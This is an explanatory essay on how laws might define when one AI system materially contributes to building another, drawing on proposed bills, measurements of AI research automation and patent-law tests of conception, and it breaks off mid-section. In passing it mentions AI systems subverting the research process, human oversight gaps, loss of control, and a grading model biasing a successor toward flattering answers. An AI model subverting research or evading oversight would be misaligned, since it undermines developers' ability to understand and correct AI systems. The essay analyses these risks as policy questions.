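# When has an AI system materially contributed to developing another AI? Inventorship and authorship tests as regulatory criteria

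## Why would a law need to say when one AI helped build another?

Companies use existing artificial intelligence (AI) systems in AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of creating and improving AI systems. An older model may write part of the code that trains a newer one, produce some of its training examples, grade its answers or propose the next experiment. People in the field call it recursive self-improvement when each system helps build a more capable successor, which then helps build the next. In 2026 members of the United States Congress and officials in California proposed rules for the practice, and the large AI companies have rules of their own. Few of these rules specify how much help from an AI system is enough to count. Courts and patent offices have dealt with a similar question for much longer, because they must decide whether a person's contribution to a piece of work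 makes them an inventor or author.

Any such law needs a trigger, the fact that makes a legal duty or restriction apply. "An AI helped to build this model" is a poor trigger because it is true of nearly every new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI systems already write most of the code at major AI companies. A duty triggered by any help at all would cover the whole industry, as well as a student who let a coding assistant fix one line of a training script. But if the duty applied only when an AI system did everything, it would come too late to serve as a warning. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy non-profit, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement.

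Suppose a company uses its existing model, Model A, to help build a better one, Model B. Engineers ask Model A for a program that filters the training text, and they read every line before running it. Model A also writes two million practice problems (synthetic data, or training examples produced by an AI model), of which staff check a few hundred. Late in the project, Model A proposes a change to the training method. A researcher approves it after a short discussion, and Model B learns noticeably faster. Most people would call the filtering program ordinary tool use. The training change took Model A a few minutes but may matter most to how good Model B is. Regulators would disagree about where Model A's contribution lay if one counted all its output, another counted only the output no one read, and a third judged importance.

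### How models are built, and what patents and copyright protect

A developer first collects a very large amount of text, images or other data and chooses the design of the network that will learn from it. During training, computers feed the data through the network and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, to improve its predictions. Developers call the amount of calculation this takes compute. They then train the model further on selected examples and graded answers to make it a usable assistant, and test what it can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering (writing code, running infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, working out what to try next). An AI system could do nearly all of the engineering while people did the research, and a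 single figure for the system's share of the work would not show this division.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. It ends with claims, which are numbered sentences that define exactly what it protects. A claim might cover a method of training a network in which a computer performs a specific series of steps. In the United States, the application must name the inventors, and a person qualifies by contributing to the idea behind at least one claim. An examiner or judge can therefore compare each contribution with the fixed wording of a claim. Nobody writes a sentence like this to define an AI model, which is a file of weights produced through thousands of decisions.

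Copyright protects original expression, such as the words of a novel, a photograph or the source code of a program, but leaves ideas, facts and methods free for anyone to use. Two engineers who each write a program for the same training method may each hold copyright in their own code, but neither can use that copyright to stop the other from using the method. Authorship therefore depends on who gave the work its form, rather than on who had the idea, as inventorship does.

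### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals almost entirely with AI-built AI. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in August 2026. It would amend the statute governing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's director would have to assess trends in AI capabilities, including the capability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct" AI research or development. The director could sign a memorandum of understanding to test a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) before its release only if the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to "facilitate or conduct" research and development for that model. The test would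 also have to cover the model's own ability to do such work.

The disclosure covers what Model A did to help build Model B, while the test measures what Model B could do to help build a Model C. The two can differ. For example, a company might build a model that is very good at AI research almost entirely by hand, or use heavy automation to build a model that is good only at translation.

To conduct research is to carry it out, while to facilitate research is only to make it easier, as a spelling checker does. Because the bill joins the two verbs with "or", facilitating is enough, and practically every new model is covered. The drafters could accept such broad coverage because the developer has to report an "extent", and nobody has to decide whether that extent is large enough. The bill contains no threshold, whether a percentage, a list of tasks, or a level at which a further duty begins.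 The director also decides which systems are frontier systems.

The bill's examples of what the director may request are a metric that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of the extent to which it used AI "without human review", and a description of the method behind that estimate. The bill does not define "human review". The engineers who read every line of Model A's filtering program clearly reviewed it. It is less clear whether the staff who looked at a few hundred of two million practice problems reviewed the whole batch or only those few hundred. Two companies with identical practices could therefore report very different figures, and the descriptions of their methods would show NIST why without making the figures comparable. A researcher can also review and accept a finished experiment without having thought of it, whereas patent inventorship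 depends on who thought of the invention.

The bill would bind developers only by agreement. It limits what the director may sign, but it doesn't require any company to sign anything and sets no penalty. Rep. George Whitesides describes its aim more boldly in his office's announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. He said that federal evaluators would learn "who is actually training and improving these models", which is close to a question about authorship. The announcement presents the bill as a response to Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

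The bill does not seem to have advanced past introduction. PRIA's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* entry, on a site that tracks legislation, lists it as H.R. 10180 and gives its September status as "Introduced", with Harrigan as the only cosponsor and no recorded votes. No later action had been found by early December. The bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

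### Other wordings

Two months before the monitoring bill, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed a narrower definition. His text, which the U.S. House of Representatives published as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have given companies a defence against antitrust claims when they shared information about certain AI risks, or when they jointly delayed training or releasing AI after notifying the government in writing. One of those risks was that AI could improve AI autonomously or "substantially facilitate the autonomous improvement" of its capabilities. The improvement also had to create a reasonable risk of a listed harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a loss of human control over the system.

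Much falls outside this wording. The improvement itself has to be autonomous, so if people direct it, Model A's help does not count, however great it is. The drafters left "substantially" undefined, although they defined "exclusive purpose" as a use in which no more than an "insubstantial part" serves other ends. The amendment is also unusual because its definition opened the way to a permission, so companies would have wanted a broad reading, whereas they would argue for a narrow one if a ban used the same words.

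The amendment was to the annual defence bill. A House Rules Committee resolution identifies Print 119–33 as the text of H.R. 8800, the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027, and limits floor debate to amendments the committee listed. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* page, which tracks those amendments, has no entry for Latta between Langworthy and Lee, where alphabetical order would put him. His proposal therefore appears not to have reached the floor, though its substance could have survived in another form.

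Scientists had proposed a stricter limit two years earlier, in March 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a list of red lines in Beijing. Under one of them, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". The statement extends this to the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so Model B counts even if it shares nothing with Model A. A person must both agree beforehand and take part, so on a literal reading a fully automated project would cross the line even with signed approval from the chief executive. The statement does not define how much a person must do to have assisted, and someone who only rents the computers has assisted in some sense.

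Company safety policies mostly measure how much a model can speed up or automate AI research, rather than whether it helped build a particular system. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI R&D. One sign of that is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has one level for models whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for models that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. The 2025 versions of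 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher.

These thresholds concern what a model can do or how fast a whole company is moving. None of them requires anyone to decide whether Model A contributed materially to Model B. A company can judge its own speed from internal data, but comparing it with 2024 gets harder every year because nobody observes how fast the same researchers would now work without AI.

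### Disclosure, restriction and responsibility

A law can use a definition of AI contribution to require disclosure, restrict an activity or assign responsibility, and each use needs a different degree of precision.

A loose definition is often enough for disclosure. If it is too broad, companies file some unnecessary reports, but the regulator can compare the answers, learn the usual range and tighten the wording later. Words like "facilitate" are therefore tolerable in the House monitoring bill, provided that the developer explains how it arrived at its numbers.

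A restriction is harder to write, because a company has to know in advance whether it covers a piece of work. Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a bill that would ban models that recursively self-improve until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, according to a summary he gave CNBC (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). If "recursively self-improve" covers the approved training change in the Model A example, the ban would stop much current research. If it covers only systems that work with nobody in charge, a company could avoid the ban by having a person click "approve".

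The draft SAFE AI Act would leave a regulator to set the limits on automated AI development. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) quote provisions that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models, limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI R&D. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay they call the bill's biggest problem.

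On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers also introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker would cap the share of compute that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the cap quarterly, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). To apply the cap, someone must first classify every computing job as self-improvement or other work, and a job in which Model A generates practice problems for Model B could count as either.

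Anthropic has adopted its own rule of waiting 14 days before it uses its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. A waiting period avoids the question of how much help is too much, since it delays all help. It still requires a decision about what counts as improving a future model, such as whether an engineer may ask the new model to find a bug in a shared data tool on the third day.

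Responsibility raises a different problem, because several parties may have contributed and the law has to choose among them. Suppose one company supplies Model A, another uses it to build Model B, and Model B causes serious damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, observes that New York's RAISE Act and California's S.B. 53 place obligations only on model developers, while the failed California bill S.B. 1047 would also have covered compute providers and auditors. Under a law that covers only developers, the supplier of Model A is responsible for Model B only if Model A's role in building it makes the supplier a developer of Model B too. S.B. 53 uses the phrase "materially contribute" for harm rather than for development, defining a catastrophic risk as one where the developer's conduct will "materially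 contribute" to mass casualties or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Inventorship law comes closest to the regulator's task on this question of responsibility, since patent offices and courts regularly decide which of several contributors count as inventors and which only helped.

### What slowing down would cost

When a definition triggers a restriction, drawing it too broadly can block useful work. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found the term "pacing" in the Pacing the Frontier letter vague enough to cover many policies. Its analysts ask, for instance, whether pacing should apply to AI R&D above a certain speed or to work on particular capabilities. They also warn against treating a slowdown lightly, because more advanced AI could bring economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. They still want the government to prepare, partly because they expect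 public fear would otherwise lead to a cruder policy, such as a ban on new data centres.

Under IFP's own proposal, the government would specify which automated AI R&D activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them through careful analysis. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its compute and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely or towards research that makes further automation safer. This is sensible, but it depends entirely on the thresholds, and setting a threshold for an "automated activity" requires the definition that the monitoring bill lacks.

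*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up, and that progress would still seem fast. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable but called for legal speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". That wording leaves partial recursive self-improvement, which companies have now, to some other rule.

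A law can pace AI development without testing whether one AI contributed to another. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level come into existence. Under that approach, it doesn't matter who or what built Model B. Many American bills base their coverage on training compute, as CSIS notes, and compute is easier to measure than intellectual contribution. But these triggers miss part of the concern. IFP identifies two ways automated AI R&D could add to risk: it could make dangers arrive sooner, and it could reduce human oversight of how systems are developed. A capability limit addresses the first but does little about a Model B of modest ability whose makers no longer understand how it came to work as it does. A compute limit may miss a model that became strong on little compute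 because Model A found a more efficient way to train it.

### Enough human, or too much AI

A regulator who wants a test of contribution can draw on long experience in patent and copyright law. But patent examiners and copyright courts decide whether a human did enough, while a regulator applying the proposed AI rules would decide whether an AI system did too much. The evidence may be the same, including chat logs and code histories. The company may also want to show a large human contribution in both cases, first to keep its patent and second to avoid the restriction.

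Identifying the inventor of a method doesn't settle how much an AI contributed to developing it, or vice versa. Suppose a researcher works out a new training method in full detail, and Model A then writes all the code, runs four hundred experiments and finishes in a day what would have taken a team two months. The researcher may well be the sole inventor and the patent valid, but a regulator worried about the speed of AI development would see an enormous AI contribution. Suppose instead that Model A proposes the method in a single paragraph and forty engineers spend half a year making it work. Measured by hours or lines of code, Model A did almost nothing, yet the company may have no human inventor to name for the central idea.

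## What do AI systems now contribute to building new ones?

In 2026 the large AI companies began to publish figures on the share of their research and engineering done by AI systems. Some figures count lines of code or finished tasks, while others compare the pace of progress with an earlier period. The same company can therefore look almost fully automated or mostly human, depending on the measure.

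### Code

By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the shared codebase that the company's products and research run on. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic measures this share in lines of code, and counts only lines that reach production and that its records can trace to Claude. Some of the remaining lines come from ordinary programs that generate code automatically. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an Alphabet figure from early 2026 that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. The two companies may count differently, which could explain part of the gap.

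A line count gives equal weight to a line that renames a file and a line that changes how the model learns. It also leaves out who decided the line was needed.

### Tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and a second report with the same main title, published on 18 November, both concern coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own for minutes or hours at a time. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work, and between August and mid-October agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25%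 of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These are percentages of the tasks researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed what they hand over. The rates understate how much the agents have improved if researchers now assign harder tasks, or overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well.

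The results also depend on what counts as success. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and excluded cases with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. If only unaided successes count, a six-hour task that needed one sentence of correction adds nothing to the success rate, even though the agent did nearly all the work.

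OpenAI also measures how much its staff use agents. By mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and by October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Both figures measure inputs, so they count agent work even if it produces nothing useful.

### Choosing what to work on

AI systems do much less of the planning and goal-setting. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction, although every category had grown since January. Anthropic also reports that Claude is far behind skilled people at choosing goals.

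Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions, deliberately picked because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because of how the moments were picked, these percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers overall. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

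Agents can do more when a person has chosen the question. In another Anthropic project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

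This division of labour may not last long. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation. If that trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

### Pace

Asking people how much AI speeds them up is simple, but their answers may be inaccurate. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote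 that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions (METR, 2026). METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions of this kind.

A small METR team later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

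This estimate rests mainly on a capability index that combines many benchmark scores on one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the change. Mowshowitz points out that someone with only the released models could argue that the rate was steady apart from a single jump at Mythos, and that the unreleased models made this argument hard to sustain.

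The pace of AI development is easier to measure than to explain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. They tentatively guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. On a simple reading, a company that now moves at twice its old pace would move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. But METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause, according to *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026).

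Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything would probably not have settled the matter.

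Outside access changed what the public learned. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and the company called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

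The threshold in Anthropic's current safety policy includes a test of AI contribution. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version as having two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to the automation of AI R&D rather than to more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The second condition is about cause, like a rule on Model A's contribution to Model B, but it applies to a whole company, and the word "plausibly" makes it easy to meet.

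### Epoch AI's scale and Chan's metrics

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, proposes a list of more than sixty tasks to show which parts of the work AI has taken over. The tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing research, building code and datasets, running training and other jobs, analysing results, and communicating them. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. Epoch's researchers rate each task from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI automates it.

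| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, in the same way as before |
| 2 | Makes parts of the task noticeably faster or better | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
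| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| 5 | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Between levels 3 and 4, the person's role changes from assembling the work to approving it. This is close to the distinction many regulators care about, but the scale does not specify how carefully the person must check the work, just as the House bill does not define "human review".

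Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. Averaging them would also be risky, because the sixty tasks don't matter equally. An AI system at level 5 for writing summaries and level 1 for choosing experiments has the same average as one with those levels reversed. Epoch also notes that AI systems might someday do research in ways that look nothing like current human work, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what mattered.

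Chan and colleagues are interested in both the extent and the effects of "AI R&D automation", which they define as any use of AI to carry out research, from suggesting hypotheses to running the whole process. Several of their metrics track its extent within a company by measuring how researchers spend their time, how many researchers there are, how the company divides its compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital (such as computers) instead of labour. Staff surveys would collect productivity estimates, and tests of AI systems on research tasks would give earlier warning of what the systems could automate. The most demanding of these tests are randomised trials that compare people with AI systems.

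Other metrics concern oversight, which the paper defines as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more work, or widen it by producing more work than they can check. To track the gap, a company would record when it uses AI for high-stakes decisions, what its AI systems have permission to do, and any incidents in which an AI system subverted the research process. It would also look back at defects that reviewers had missed. Chan and colleagues warn that no metric is reliable alone. For instance, using AI for more important decisions while defects in AI-generated work rise would be much more worrying than either change alone. For confidential reports to governments, the paper suggests starting with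 high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute and capital share.

### Why the numbers disagree

An AI system can write most of a team's code and speed up the team's work only modestly, because coding is only part of the job. Suppose coding took 40% of a research team's time before AI, and an AI system now writes 80% of the code, with each piece it writes taking the team a tenth of the time it used to. Coding time falls from 40% of the old total to 11.2%, made up of 8% for the code people still write and 3.2% for specifying and checking the AI system's code. The other work still takes 60%, so the whole job takes 71.2% of the time it once did, and the team is about 1.4 times as fast.

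Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. If a kind of work took up a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Even if coding took no time, the team above would be at most 1.67 times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Human review has become a bottleneck there because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

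The same reasoning makes it hard to interpret another Anthropic figure, that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the figure implies for research as a whole. In every standard economic model Kwa used, a researcher's total output more than doubles if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about the assumptions. A commenter on Kwa's note describes a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. That team's merged code would grow much faster than its number of successful ideas.

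A deeper objection is that AI changes which work people do. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would otherwise have left this useful work undone, so it would be wrong to say that Claude saved the company four years.

When researchers do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured speed-up can be heavily distorted. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours a week on experiments and four hours making four charts. AI then cuts the time for a chart from an hour to three minutes but doesn't speed up the experiments. The researcher now makes 40 charts in two hours and spends 38 hours on experiments. Doing this new week's work by hand would take 78 hours, so the researcher seems almost twice as productive. But the old week's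 work would now take 36.2 hours, a speed-up of only 1.1 times. Both calculations are correct, but the real gain depends on how much the extra 36 charts are worth.

Anthropic tried to avoid the problem in its poll by asking about projects that people would have worked on regardless, but those projects are hard to picture after months of doing others. The same shift affects estimates for the industry. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the engineering speed-up at 1.4 at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic, and attributes part of the rise to people moving to work where AI helps more.

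### Six contributions to Model B

Suppose now that the company building Model B uses Model A in six ways. Model A:

1. writes 80% of Model B's training code from engineers' specifications;
2. generates 30% of its post-training examples, those used after the main training run;
3. grades Model B's answers during training;
4. finds, by automated search, a change that cuts training compute by 15%, which staff adopt without knowing why it works;
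5. proposes 200 research ideas, of which a researcher picks and tests one;
6. monitors the training run and restarts failed jobs.

Staff at this company might rate the six on Epoch's scale roughly as follows, though another company could defend different levels.

| Contribution | Type of work | Likely level | Figure the company might report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Building | 3 or 4 | 80% of lines |
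| Post-training examples | Building | 4 | 30% of examples |
| Grading | Running | 5 | Number of answers graded |
| Compute-saving change | Designing | 4 | 15% less training compute |
| Research ideas | Deciding | 1 or 2 | 200 proposed, one tested |
| Monitoring | Running | 5 | Number of jobs restarted |

The 80% figure is by far the most impressive, but the engineers' specifications may have determined most of what the code does. Monitoring ranks at the top of the scale but could have the least effect on Model B, since a restarted job ideally produces the same model as one that never failed. The research ideas could support almost any claim about Model A's contribution, because Model A may have supplied nearly all the ideas that anyone wrote down, but a person rejected or ignored 199 of them.

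Grading is easy to overlook because it produces no code or ideas. Model B gives several answers to a question, Model A scores them, and the training program adjusts Model B's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If Model A scores long or flattering answers slightly higher, then over millions of questions Model B will tend to give such answers, even if no engineer intended this. The post-training examples can have a similar effect. If they are Model A's own answers, using them is a form of distillation, in which one model acquires another's abilities by training on its outputs.

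The automated search behind the compute-saving change would work like Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which generates many candidate programs, tests them and builds on the ones that score best. With the original compute budget, a 15% saving would let the company do about 18% more training. The staff decided to use the change and could still reverse that decision, so they have control over it. But Chan and colleagues also require understanding for oversight. The staff lack this understanding, and they could not say in advance whether the change would still work on a larger model.

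## What separates conceiving an invention from carrying it out?

American patent law divides inventing into conception and reduction to practice. Conception means forming in the mind a definite and complete idea of the invention as it will work in practice. Reduction to practice means making the invention and showing that it works, or filing a patent application that describes it fully. Only people who contribute to conception are inventors, however much skill or labour others put into reduction to practice. A regulator who could draw this line in AI development could distinguish an AI system that carries out people's ideas from one that supplies ideas itself.

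### The AZT case

The leading judgment is *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), from the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals for the whole United States. The case concerned AZT, the first drug approved to treat HIV.

After scientists identified HIV in 1984, the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began testing compounds against two related mouse viruses. Janet Rideout, one of its scientists, chose AZT, a known compound, for these tests in October. It worked well against both viruses, even at low concentrations. By 6 February 1985 the company had drafted a patent application for treating HIV with AZT, which gave the compound's structure, the doses and the ways to give it. The company did not yet know whether AZT acted on HIV itself.

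Samuel Broder's group at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, could find out because it had a test that used live HIV and a special line of human immune cells. Burroughs Wellcome sent the group AZT under the name "Compound S", and in mid-February Broder's colleague Hiroaki Mitsuya found it highly active against the virus.

Two generic drug makers that later wanted to sell AZT argued that Broder and Mitsuya were joint inventors, because the company had only hoped the drug would work until the NIH tested it. One of the drug makers, Barr, had a licence from the government, which would have held a share of the patents if its scientists were joint inventors. The right to sell the drug therefore depended on whether a test could be part of inventing it.

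The court held that Broder and Mitsuya were not co-inventors on five of the six patents. An inventor doesn't need to know that an invention will work, and the reasons for choosing an approach are irrelevant. The draft application showed that the company's scientists already had a specific drug and a specific way of using it, and the NIH test only confirmed that it worked. The judges accepted that Broder and Mitsuya were more than a "pair of hands", because they had used considerable skill and very few other people could have interpreted the results, but such expertise does not make someone an inventor if the idea is already complete.

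### How a court looks for conception

The judgment can be turned into a rough procedure. A court:

1. reads the patent claim, because the inventor must have conceived every feature in it;
2. works out what each person had in mind and when, since a specific solution counts but a general goal or research plan does not;
3. asks whether a person of ordinary skill in the field could have done the rest without extensive research or experimentation;
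4. looks at what happened next, because long redesign after repeated failures suggests that the idea was not settled;
5. requires evidence beyond the inventor's own word, preferably a document from the time.

The person of ordinary skill is a hypothetical person who knows the standard methods of the field but has no inventive insight. William Robinson's 1890 patent treatise, which the law firm Foley & Lardner quotes in its collection of statements on conception, put the work left to such a person in "the department of construction, not creation". For example, an engineer might ask for a program that removes any document sharing more than 80% of its five-word phrases with an earlier one. A competent programmer can write that. If the engineer asks only for a way to clean the data so that the model learns faster, nearly all the inventing remains to be done.

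Judge Alan Lourie, who agreed with the result on the five patents, objected to the use of later events. In his view, a failed experiment cannot change whether an idea was complete on an earlier date. This is logically right, but a court cannot look into anyone's mind, and what people did next is often the best evidence of how settled their idea was.

### When the idea comes only with success

Sometimes nobody can describe an invention until an experiment produces it. In *Amgen, Inc. v. Chugai Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd.* (1991), the Federal Circuit considered Amgen's patent on the isolated human gene for erythropoietin (EPO), a protein that stimulates the body to make red blood cells.

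In 1981 Fritsch, a scientist at the rival company Genetics Institute, planned to find this gene using probes, short pieces of DNA that stick to a matching stretch of a gene. Because nobody knew the gene's exact sequence, he would make every probe that could code for a small piece of the protein, and do this for two different regions. Fu-Kuen Lin at Amgen used this kind of strategy to isolate the gene in September 1983, and Fritsch isolated it in May 1984.

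The court rejected Genetics Institute's argument that Fritsch was the earlier inventor because he had thought of the strategy first. The claim covered a particular piece of DNA, and until someone isolated it, neither man could describe its structure or distinguish it from other genes except by what it did. An idea no more specific than that was "simply a wish to know the identity" of the material. Lin conceived the invention only when he isolated the gene. Lawyers call this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice.

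Fritsch also lacked a dependable method. Several companies, including both sides in the case, had failed with his approach, and one expert put the chance of success in 1983 at 50 percent at most. The court required an inventor to have both a detailed idea of the gene's makeup and a way to obtain it. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists knew the structure of AZT and how to make it, so they lacked only proof of its effect on HIV.

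### Must an inventor know that the idea will work?

The question arose again in May 2025 in *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute*, a dispute over the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. The tool uses an RNA molecule to guide a protein, Cas9, to a chosen place in DNA, and the protein cuts the DNA there. In 2012 a team from the universities of California and Vienna and Emmanuelle Charpentier (together called CVC) showed that the tool cut DNA outside cells. The disputed invention was a version with a single guide RNA that worked inside eukaryotic cells, such as those of animals and plants.

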